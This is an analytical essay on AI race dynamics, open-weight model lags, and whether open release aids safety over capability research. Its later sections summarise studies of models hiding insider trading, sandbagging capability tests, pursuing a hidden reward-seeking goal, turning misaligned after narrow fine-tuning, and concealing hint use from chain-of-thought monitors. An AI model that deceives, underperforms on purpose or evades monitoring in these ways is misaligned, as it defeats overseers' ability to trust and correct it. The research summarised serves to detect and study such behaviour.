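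Bostrom judged the effects of closer competition on both politics and control to be negative overall from the standpoint of someone trying to minimise existential risk. He reached a different view for someone who prioritises people alive today. Almost 1% of the population dies each year, so such a person has a strong reason to want the benefits of AI sooner, and openness may bring them sooner.

### A mathematical model of the race

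*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the competition argument into a small model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

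A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, each team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε.

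- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The rise is bigger when μ is small, because the teams are bunched together and a slight gain overtakes more of them. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), which equals se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
- With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

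In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

s = μ/(ne)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Above this level, each team does better by cutting safety, and below it, each does better by adding some. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

| Teams (n) | Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Safety level (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
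| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

Sharing methods makes developers more alike (a smaller μ) and lets more of them into the race (a larger n). Both changes increase the risk. But sharing might also reduce e, the hostility between teams, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest shared technologies and discoveries as one way to build trust. With two teams, halving both μ and e leaves the risk at 50%, so in this version of the model openness does harm only if it reduces μ by a larger proportion than e. Bostrom's conclusion depends on assuming that openness reduces hostility only slightly.

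### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. Their formulas give these risks for two teams.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 67% | 33% | 78% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% | 67% |

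Ignorance is safest in all three columns, and the paper finds the same pattern in general. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks to make up for it. When everybody's capability is known, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends only on its lead over the second team. If Δ is that lead, the winner chooses

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. At the highest enmity, e = 1, the winner can afford exactly as much safety as it has lead. This is Bostrom's argument about narrow leads in its simplest form. With two teams and μ = 1, the average lead is a third, so the average risk is two thirds.

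"Racing to the Precipice" suggested in 2013 that real developers were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now compare their models on public rankings within days of release, so the bottom row of the table probably describes them better. This is a problem for people who want developers to be open about capabilities. Published test scores help governments and the public prepare, but a leading developer can also use them to judge how much it can neglect safety and still stay ahead.

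Adding competitors sometimes lowers the risk. If teams know only their own capability and μ is large, having more teams makes it less likely that a weak, risk-taking team wins. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

### What the model leaves out

The percentages are useful for comparing situations, but they aren't forecasts. Every team in the model has the same enmity towards every other, chooses its safety level once, and knows exactly how dangerous that choice is. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, whereas in reality a careless developer in third place could also do a lot of damage. The model also leaves out regulators who could set a minimum level of safety and customers who refuse to buy unreliable products. If an AI has to be reliable before anyone can use it, some safety work also helps a team win.

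The results also depend on how the model represents hostility. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's later model, when rivals are very hostile, the risk can fall if the trailing developer catches up.

For a decision about openness, the most important omission is that safety always costs the same amount of capability. This is easy to change. Suppose that each unit of safety costs a team k units of its score, so that the team with the highest c − ks wins. Repeating the derivation gives

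s = μ/(nek)

Sharing safety methods reduces k. If two teams with e = 1 start at μ = 1 and k = 1, sharing capability methods until μ is 0.5 raises the risk from 50% to 75%. Also sharing safety methods until k is 0.5 brings the risk back to 50%. If the teams share only safety methods, the risk falls to zero. The calculation supports Bostrom's view that openness about safety techniques is good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He also favoured it because outside researchers may be less biased about a system's safety than the people building it.

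### How far behind open-weight models are

The danger in a real race depends on the size of the lead. Most public measurements of the lead compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, usually by counting the months between the release of an open model and that of the latest closed model it can match.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyberattack skills of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, at levels from technical novice to expert. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the same tasks.

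AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks by themselves. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. The overall estimate of the lag is therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

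AISI considers the network result the weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. The networks also have no defenders trying to stop the attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Measurements of general ability vary more. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found in May 2026 that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. Its method counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model's lead is larger than statistical error. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses its own mix of tests, some unpublished. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*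 (2026) puts that model level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI had previously found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The latest figure for cyber skills, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is from October.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
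|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | April | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May | General | Best available on each day | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI | July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

These estimates leave it unclear whether the gap is still closing. AISI's cyber gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch's general gap widened slightly over a similar period, and Epoch's October cyber estimate is at the top of AISI's July range. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer trend. It divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models match the first closed model of each era in half the time they took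 in the era before. But the trend has only three points, and the last depends on which closed model counts as the first of its era. Open models took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2, compared with 8.5 months to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

The real lead may also be longer than the tables suggest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more directly for the public ones. Closed developers also hold models back before release. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay at 218 days for GPT-4. A developer deciding whether it has time to pause would measure its lead from the day its model was ready, which could add months.

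A lag also measures only how long open models took to catch up in the past. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on a widely used index, level with a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model already scored 60. That lag doesn't show how long an open model will need to reach 60, especially after a sudden advance. In April, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had recorded, and it warned that its estimate of the lag didn't predict how soon open models would match them.

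Even so, the figures are close to Bostrom's example. Six months of extra control work would use up most or all of a lead of four to seven months. A leading developer also has limited room to accept a weaker but safer system. Epoch's average gap was 8 points on its index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A safety method that lowered a leading model's score by more than that would put it below the best open-weight model.

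### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and said it would release the weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). In a broader ranking of text answers, it placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, at a 40% lower price. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. An analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded to the launch with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

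Moonshot's own results were more mixed. On the 35 benchmarks it published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Cloutier and colleagues scored K3 above Fable 5 on tests they selected but still preferred Fable for their daily work.

The gap was large for cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and with the strongest American models, whose outer safeguards the testers had switched off.

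| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attacks that took full control of the target program (of 41) | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has initial access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed, so the company can't withdraw that ability.

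So K3 narrowed the gap on some commercially important tasks but did not close it on those that matter most for security. In October, Epoch estimated that a newer open model was still six to seven months behind in cyber skills, which is consistent with this.

The release of K3 doesn't seem to have earned much goodwill. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration had weighed measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. In the racing model's terms, K3 made the teams more alike without visibly reducing the enmity between them.

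### Why the followers stay close

A follower can stay close to the leaders because they publish their work, because other followers publish theirs, or because it has enough chips, good researchers and ways to copy closed models. Bostrom's argument is about publication, so how well it applies depends on how much each of these helps followers catch up.

The size of the open-closed gap also depends on which developers release their weights. If Moonshot had kept K3 closed, the gap would have looked wider even though no developer's models were weaker. Developers often change their release policies. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after the success of DeepSeek's open-weight R1, while Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases.

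The leaders should have an advantage in chips. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI guesses that the ratio between American and Chinese developers has been fairly steady, and that this has kept the gap in capability steady. The leaders probably have an advantage in talent too. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

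Followers make up some of the difference by copying, which they can do even when the leader publishes little. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months. Knowing that a method works helps followers decide where to focus their effort. Epoch AI still doubts that copied ideas could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. It finds distillation a more convincing explanation and guesses that it could reduce the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten.

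K3's uneven results fit that explanation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why K3 was so far behind on cyberattacks. American developers block many requests for working attacks, so a competitor would find it much easier to collect their models' answers about web design. But K3 might also be weak at cyberattacks because learning to attack software takes a lot of trial and error, which uses computing power that Moonshot may not have had.

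Most Chinese laboratories publish their code and weights. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) argues that this openness lets them innovate close to the frontier despite having fewer chips. Sharing spares each laboratory from repeating the others' experiments, much as teams within a large company avoid repeating each other's. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March.

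American developers can also read the papers and download the weights that Chinese laboratories release. They can use DeepSeek's published methods while keeping their own secret, so Chinese openness helps both sides. It probably helps the Chinese laboratories somewhat more, because they have smaller budgets for experiments, but nobody has published an estimate of how much openness, chips, talent and copying each contribute to their progress.

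The leaders' own openness probably does little to help followers catch up in 2026, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models closed. Openness mattered more when the race began, because Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017, and every follower builds on it. A leading developer that stopped publishing today would therefore protect its next discovery for some months, but wouldn't recover the lead lost through earlier publications.

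A leading closed developer also faces pressure from its nearest competitors, which are closed too. Cloutier and colleagues count that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average since late 2025. If either stopped for six months to finish its control work, the other would probably overtake it well before an open-weight model did.

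## Whether open release helps safety research more than capability research

One drawback of openness is that it shortens leads. Its supporters reply that open release also lets outside researchers make AI safer. But outsiders who can study a model's dangers can also improve its performance. Bostrom says these effects seem at first glance to balance out, because secrecy stops outside experts from doing either. Open release therefore favours safety only if it helps safety research more than capability research.

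As with automated research, the gains to compare are proportional speed-ups. Suppose a release makes safety research faster by a fraction s and capability research faster by a fraction c. If s and c are equal, the safety margin moves closer to zero but doesn't change sign, so late safety methods are still late. They can arrive in time only if s is larger than c. Both fractions should exclude any speed-up outsiders could have got without the release, for instance by paying to use the model through its developer's service.

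### Self-deception and public spirit

One of Bostrom's two reasons why safety might gain more is that developers can deceive themselves more easily about safety than about performance. A developer that overrates its model's abilities finds out quickly, when the model fails a test or customers complain, but one that overrates the model's safety may not find out until there is an accident. If outsiders correct this optimism, their help is worth more to safety research than to capability research. Bostrom compares this to the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which flu researchers were closest to the work and epidemiologists looked at it from a neighbouring field.

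A May 2026 review supports him. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence. The outside reviewers caught mistakes that the developer had missed. They worked from private documents, so the review did not require anyone to release a model.

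Bostrom's other reason is that safety is a public good. A company earns money from a better product, while everyone shares the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe, so outsiders may put a larger part of their effort into safety than the company does.

An open release can increase safety research by a larger proportion than capability research, even if most of the outsiders it attracts work on capability. Suppose a developer has 5 people working on safety and 95 on capability, and a release attracts 10 more people to safety and 90 more to capability. The number working on safety triples, from 5 to 15, while the number working on capability nearly doubles, from 95 to 185.

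That example holds only if the outsiders are more public-spirited than the insiders. Openness could dilute an unusually careful laboratory's focus on safety. Bostrom adds that most groups will consider themselves unusually careful and could easily use that belief as an excuse for secrecy. Outsiders also have selfish motives, which can favour capability research because it may be more fun and a better way to show off their skill.

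He also argues, on the other side, that safety work is likely to be fairly open in any case. If safety researchers already publish their methods, releasing everything else gives capability researchers much more new material than it gives safety researchers. Safety work may also be harder to divide among many scattered people. In the example above, suppose that capability research speeds up in proportion to the number of people, but safety research only in proportion to the square root of that number. Tripling the safety staff then makes safety research about 1.7 times as fast, while capability research becomes about 1.9 times as fast, so capability research now has the advantage.

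Safety work is only partly open in 2026. Leading companies publish many of their safety methods but keep their models, and much of the evidence about them, private. Further openness would add little to research that needs only published methods, but it could greatly help research on how a particular model works.

### Many eyes

The idea that outsiders make AI safer is older than Bostrom's paper and comes from open-source software. Bill Hibbard's *Open Source AI* (2008) argued that nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly to humans as it changed, because it has to carry out its intentions in a physical world that no proof can fully cover. Hibbard thought the next best thing was to have as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws in the design. He added that even if a proof were possible, it could be wrong, because mathematicians often make mistakes that other people find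 only after publication.

Hibbard also argued for openness on political grounds, because the people who design and pay for a superhuman AI make decisions for all of humanity and will be strongly tempted to serve themselves. Transparency is the usual remedy for such corruption, and he thought it had to include the AI's design. He rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose secrets may be safer with a few people because those people would lose by using the weapons, whereas a small group that used AI selfishly would become more powerful.

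Goertzel and Pitt similarly distrusted "self-appointed elite groups". They warned that someone could subvert a secret project's leadership or seize the project by force, or that a member could defect with the technology. They also cited Linus's law, a saying among programmers: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In their experience, closed projects rarely get criticism as thorough as public code gets.

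These early supporters knew that malicious people could use the same code. Hibbard answered that well-meaning and competent people would build better AI first and use it to stop the others. He expected progress to be gradual, giving the public time to react, and democratic governments to have far more resources than anyone else. In 2026, however, private companies lead the field. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he added that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. That requirement offers some protection when a developer publishes only code, because a small group still can't afford the training, but much less when the developer publishes the weights, because the training is already done.

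Goertzel and Pitt pointed out that terrorists make little use of the dangerous knowledge already in textbooks, probably because people who join terrorist groups seldom have the skill to turn it into working technology. They admitted that nobody could estimate how much protection this provides. Open weights reduce this protection, since a downloaded model already works and can help an unskilled user apply that knowledge.

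Even for software, there was little evidence that many eyes find flaws. Hibbard had released Vis5D, a program for displaying scientific data in three dimensions, as open source in 1989 and found its users generous and helpful. He called this evidence anecdotal. Anyone can inspect public code, but Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unreported for about two years until 2014.

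The analogy with open-source software fits trained weights less well, because nobody can read them. A programmer can point to the faulty line in a program and suggest a replacement. A flaw in a model may be spread over millions of numbers, and a researcher who discovers it usually can't say which ones to change. The fix is normally more training, which can have side effects. A software project can also merge an outsider's correction into its next version, but a model's developer may never use what an outsider finds, and copies already released still have the flaw.

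With a model's weights, researchers can run experiments that have no good equivalent through a paid service. They can record the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works on an answer, and alter them halfway through to see how the answer changes. They can also retrain the model in ways its developer would forbid, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Releasing weights is therefore more like a laboratory giving out specimens for study than like programmers checking one another's code.

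### Safety findings that needed the weights

In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, showed in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* how a model's activations can reveal a lie. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, process honest and deceptive statements, and they recorded its activations. They used these to train a probe, a simple formula that weights each activation and adds up the results to produce a deception score. They then applied the probe to situations it hadn't been trained on. In one, the model hid insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

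Given one deceptive and one honest answer picked at random, the probe scored the deceptive one higher between 96% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the test. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. A big company using it to screen a million answers, 100 of them deceptive, would catch nearly all of the 100 but also wrongly flag about 10,000 others. The researchers thought the method wasn't yet good enough to rely on, but they couldn't have tested it without the activations, which companies don't normally provide to customers.

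Another line of work began with a closed model. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's retraining service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The discovery didn't depend on open weights, though they found a weaker version of the effect in open models too.

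Explaining the effect did require access to the model's internals. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in open models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and similar material. Up to 40% of the models' answers were harmful, and 99% of those were coherent, compared with 67% under the earlier method. They also reproduced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

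In a companion paper, the same group looked for the cause in a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They subtracted the model's average activations during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. If v is the resulting direction, scaled to length one, and h is the model's activations at some point, they could remove that direction by replacing h with

h − (h·v)v

Doing this suppressed the harmful behaviour. The same direction, taken from one retrained model, also suppressed it in models that the group had retrained on different harmful material. This suggests that different kinds of bad training data can cause similar changes inside a model, which gives developers something specific to watch for.

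OpenAI's researchers published their own explanation in June 2025, based on the internals of GPT-4o. So the work required access to weights, but not public weights. Open release let people without OpenAI's permission do the work too, at about the same time and on several families of models.

An experiment by Anthropic compares levels of access more directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to do whatever it believed the system scoring its answers would reward, however odd. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with the weights and training data found the hidden goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

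One team is a small sample. The successful teams also had the training data, which most open-weight releases leave out, and searching that data was one way of finding the goal. The result therefore supports giving researchers access to both weights and training data more than releasing weights alone.

All this work also used models well below the frontier. Results from a small model may not hold for a much larger one, and the most important problems may appear only in the most capable systems. The best open models are a few months behind the frontier, but they are so large that few university groups can run experiments on them. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, more than the memory of a server with eight 141-gigabyte chips. A rival AI company can run such experiments, so more of the benefit may go to capability research as open models get bigger.

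### What competitors took from DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, together with a paper on the training method. The licence allowed distillation.

The central method was already public. DeepSeek had described it, under the name GRPO, in a paper on mathematics about a year earlier. The model writes several answers to a problem with a checkable solution, and a program rewards the correct ones. Each answer then gets a score

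(r − m)/d

where r is its reward, m is the group's average reward and d is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one answer out of four is correct and earns a reward of 1, its score is about 1.73, and each wrong answer scores about −0.58. Earlier methods usually needed a second large model to estimate how good each answer was, so GRPO saves a lot of memory.

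The R1 paper reported that a version of the model trained by this simple method alone, with no worked examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Other companies soon reported results with the same method or variants of it.

| Developer | Date in 2025 | Model trained | AIME 2024 score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
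| DeepSeek | January | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 15.6% | 71.0% |
| ByteDance, with Tsinghua University | March | Qwen2.5-32B | Near 0% | 50% |
| Alibaba | May | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 70.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | June | Mistral Medium 3 | 26.8% | 73.6% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the models differed in size and earlier training, but they do show how quickly competitors can use a published method. ByteDance's researchers also reported that following the published method wasn't enough. Their first attempt reached only 30%, against 47% for DeepSeek's own run on a model of the same size, and they suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details. One of their improvements was to skip problems where the model's answers were all right or all wrong, because all the scores are then zero and the model learns nothing. They published their code and data, so other groups could build on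 their work.

Releasing the weights also spread the ability, because a small developer could do better by training a model on a strong reasoner's output than by repeating the research. DeepSeek trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written with R1's help. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 72.6% on the same competition, while a model of that size trained directly with the reward method scored 47%.

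It is less clear how much sooner these models arrived because of R1. OpenAI had shown in 2024 that a reasoning model was possible, and Moonshot published a similar method in the same week as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's competitors would probably have built reasoning models anyway, though openness may have saved them a few months. The leading American companies don't publish their training methods, so outsiders can't tell what they learned from R1.

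R1 was useful for safety research too, because anyone could read its full reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid that of its o1 model. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models acknowledge using hints slipped into test questions. R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of the cases where it had used one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25%. This suggests that anyone monitoring a model by reading its reasoning can miss what influenced its answers. But the experiment required only visible reasoning, which a developer can provide without releasing the model openly.

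The same models often served both safety and capability research. Apollo's deception probe used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which DeepSeek had turned into a reasoning model the month before. The work on emergent misalignment and ByteDance's improved training method both used Qwen2.5. That looks a lot like Bostrom's tie, but the probe and the misalignment work didn't need a model near the frontier. Safety researchers can learn a good deal from an ordinary model that would teach rivals at the frontier little. A new training method is much more useful to competitors than such a model, and the safety findings above didn't depend on publishing one.

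### What private access allows

Outsiders can also study a closed model with its developer's permission, and METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 shows several degrees of such access.

The most limited form of access is testing through the developer's service. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, so the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of its abilities. METR concluded that the model was probably a normal step forward, partly because of a little extra evidence that Anthropic shared.

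Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the internal version of that report, which the public couldn't read. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

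Private access affected that judgement because the internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No study of an open-weight model could have revealed this, because monitoring is part of how a company runs its systems and isn't stored in the weights.

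But the public can't see those examples and has to trust the reviewers. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. Reading a report also doesn't let a researcher try a new probe or retrain the model.

Anthropic has since expanded METR's access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and workspace. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

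In November METR published two studies based on extensive internal data. One, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, shows the limits of this kind of access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

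For differential development, this is a good reason to redact. The evaluators got the evidence they needed for a safety judgement, and competitors didn't get a guide to faster research. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how many were necessary. METR also says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so it would be especially useful for other experts to examine it. Hibbard wanted openness because he didn't think the public should have to trust a few insiders. With private access, the public has to trust the evaluators as well, though they are independent enough to disagree with the company.

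Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that others can't inspect. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Even an auditor with perfect access would face this problem. Researchers can work on it with open-weight models, since many groups can try a method on the same model and check one another's results. Open weights are therefore better for developing and checking methods, while private access is better for judging a particular frontier model and the company that runs it.

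### The missing measurement

Somebody would have to measure s and c for the same release to settle the question. Anthropic's hidden-goal experiment could be a starting point. Forty teams could work with the same model, 20 on a safety problem and 20 on improving its performance. Half of each group would get the weights, and the other half could only send prompts or use a retraining service. If having the weights increased the safety teams' progress by 50% and the capability teams' by 20%, open weights would favour safety, at least per team. The result would also depend on the chosen tasks, and on how well progress on them predicts when adequate safety methods will be ready.

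The per-team results aren't enough, because they leave out how many safety and capability researchers would use the model. Finding out would require following a real release for a year or two, recording which projects used the weights, and asking independent judges which of those projects could have gone ahead without the release. A similar model that stayed closed would provide a comparison.

None of the works on either side measures whether open release helps safety research more than capability research. Bostrom only offers reasons why one effect might be larger, and Goertzel and Pitt thought it was impossible to weigh the benefits against the dangers rigorously. The technical papers show that open weights made particular safety projects possible, and the R1 results show that competitors took up a published training method within two to five months. Nobody can calculate the net effect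 from these results, because the safety papers don't estimate how much closer they brought adequate safety methods.

There is good evidence that open weights help safety research, particularly work on a model's internals, but it doesn't prove that openness helps safety research more than capability research. The case for release is strongest for a model well behind the frontier and weakest for a new training method that competitors don't have yet.

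Counting published papers would overstate how much open release favours safety research. Safety researchers usually publish what they do with an open model, but a company or military programme that uses the same model to gain an advantage has good reasons to keep its work secret.

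## How governments and militaries take open work into closed programmes

In state absorption, a government or military uses published research or models in a programme whose results it doesn't publish. An army can read the same papers and download the same weights as a university, then add secret work. Outside researchers don't see that work, so they get no benefit from it in return.

Absorption doesn't automatically put the closed programme ahead. Suppose the public field makes P units of progress in a year, the programme manages to use a fraction a of that progress, and its own staff add q units in secret. Its lead over the public field then changes by

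q − (1 − a)P

If the public field makes 100 units of progress a year (P) and the programme makes 10 on its own (q), the programme gains on the field only if it can use more than 90% of what the field produces. If it can use only 70%, it falls 20 units further behind each year. But it still makes 80 units of progress instead of the 10 it would have made alone, so a programme can get most of its strength from the public field without ever leading it.

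Rival governments can adopt the same open work. If their armies use it equally well, neither gains an advantage, though both end up with more dangerous weapons. A release changes the balance between them only if one army uses it better or needed it more.

### What published work doesn't supply

Bostrom notes that copying an idea takes time and effort, and that companies do original research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill to use other people's results. Copying open work takes governments time and effort too. A military programme needs skilled staff, chips to run or retrain a model, and data about its own tasks, which public collections rarely contain.

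Some defence researchers think these obstacles are so large that militaries can publish their own work with little risk. Léveillé (2019), who had spent nearly a decade building AI for US defence programmes, urged the Pentagon to release algorithms and selected data. *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition* cites public contests in which the best entries scored almost the same. In a 2017 image-recognition contest, 29 of 38 entries were more than 95% accurate. In another contest, to fool an image classifier, the top five of 91 entries scored between 75% and 78%. A rival who obtained the Pentagon's algorithm would therefore gain little over what anyone could already download. The rival would also have to adapt it to different sensors, hardware and ways of fighting, and a target-recognition model can lose much of its accuracy on the wrong kind of imagery. Léveillé argues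 that the military mainly needs to hide what it intends to do with the technology.

This is a good argument about algorithms that dozens of teams could have written, but a weaker one about the weights of a large model, because few organisations can afford the training. Léveillé also assumed that the US government would be neither far ahead of nor far behind the public field.

Restricted access to chips seems to limit Chinese military research somewhat. Reuters examined Chinese patents, papers and purchasing records in an investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post in October 2025. It found 35 recent patent applications in which military-linked academics mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, which the United States stopped exporting to China in 2022, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. A senior colonel at a military university said the restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".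 Nvidia, which has a commercial interest, said China had more than enough domestic chips for its military needs.

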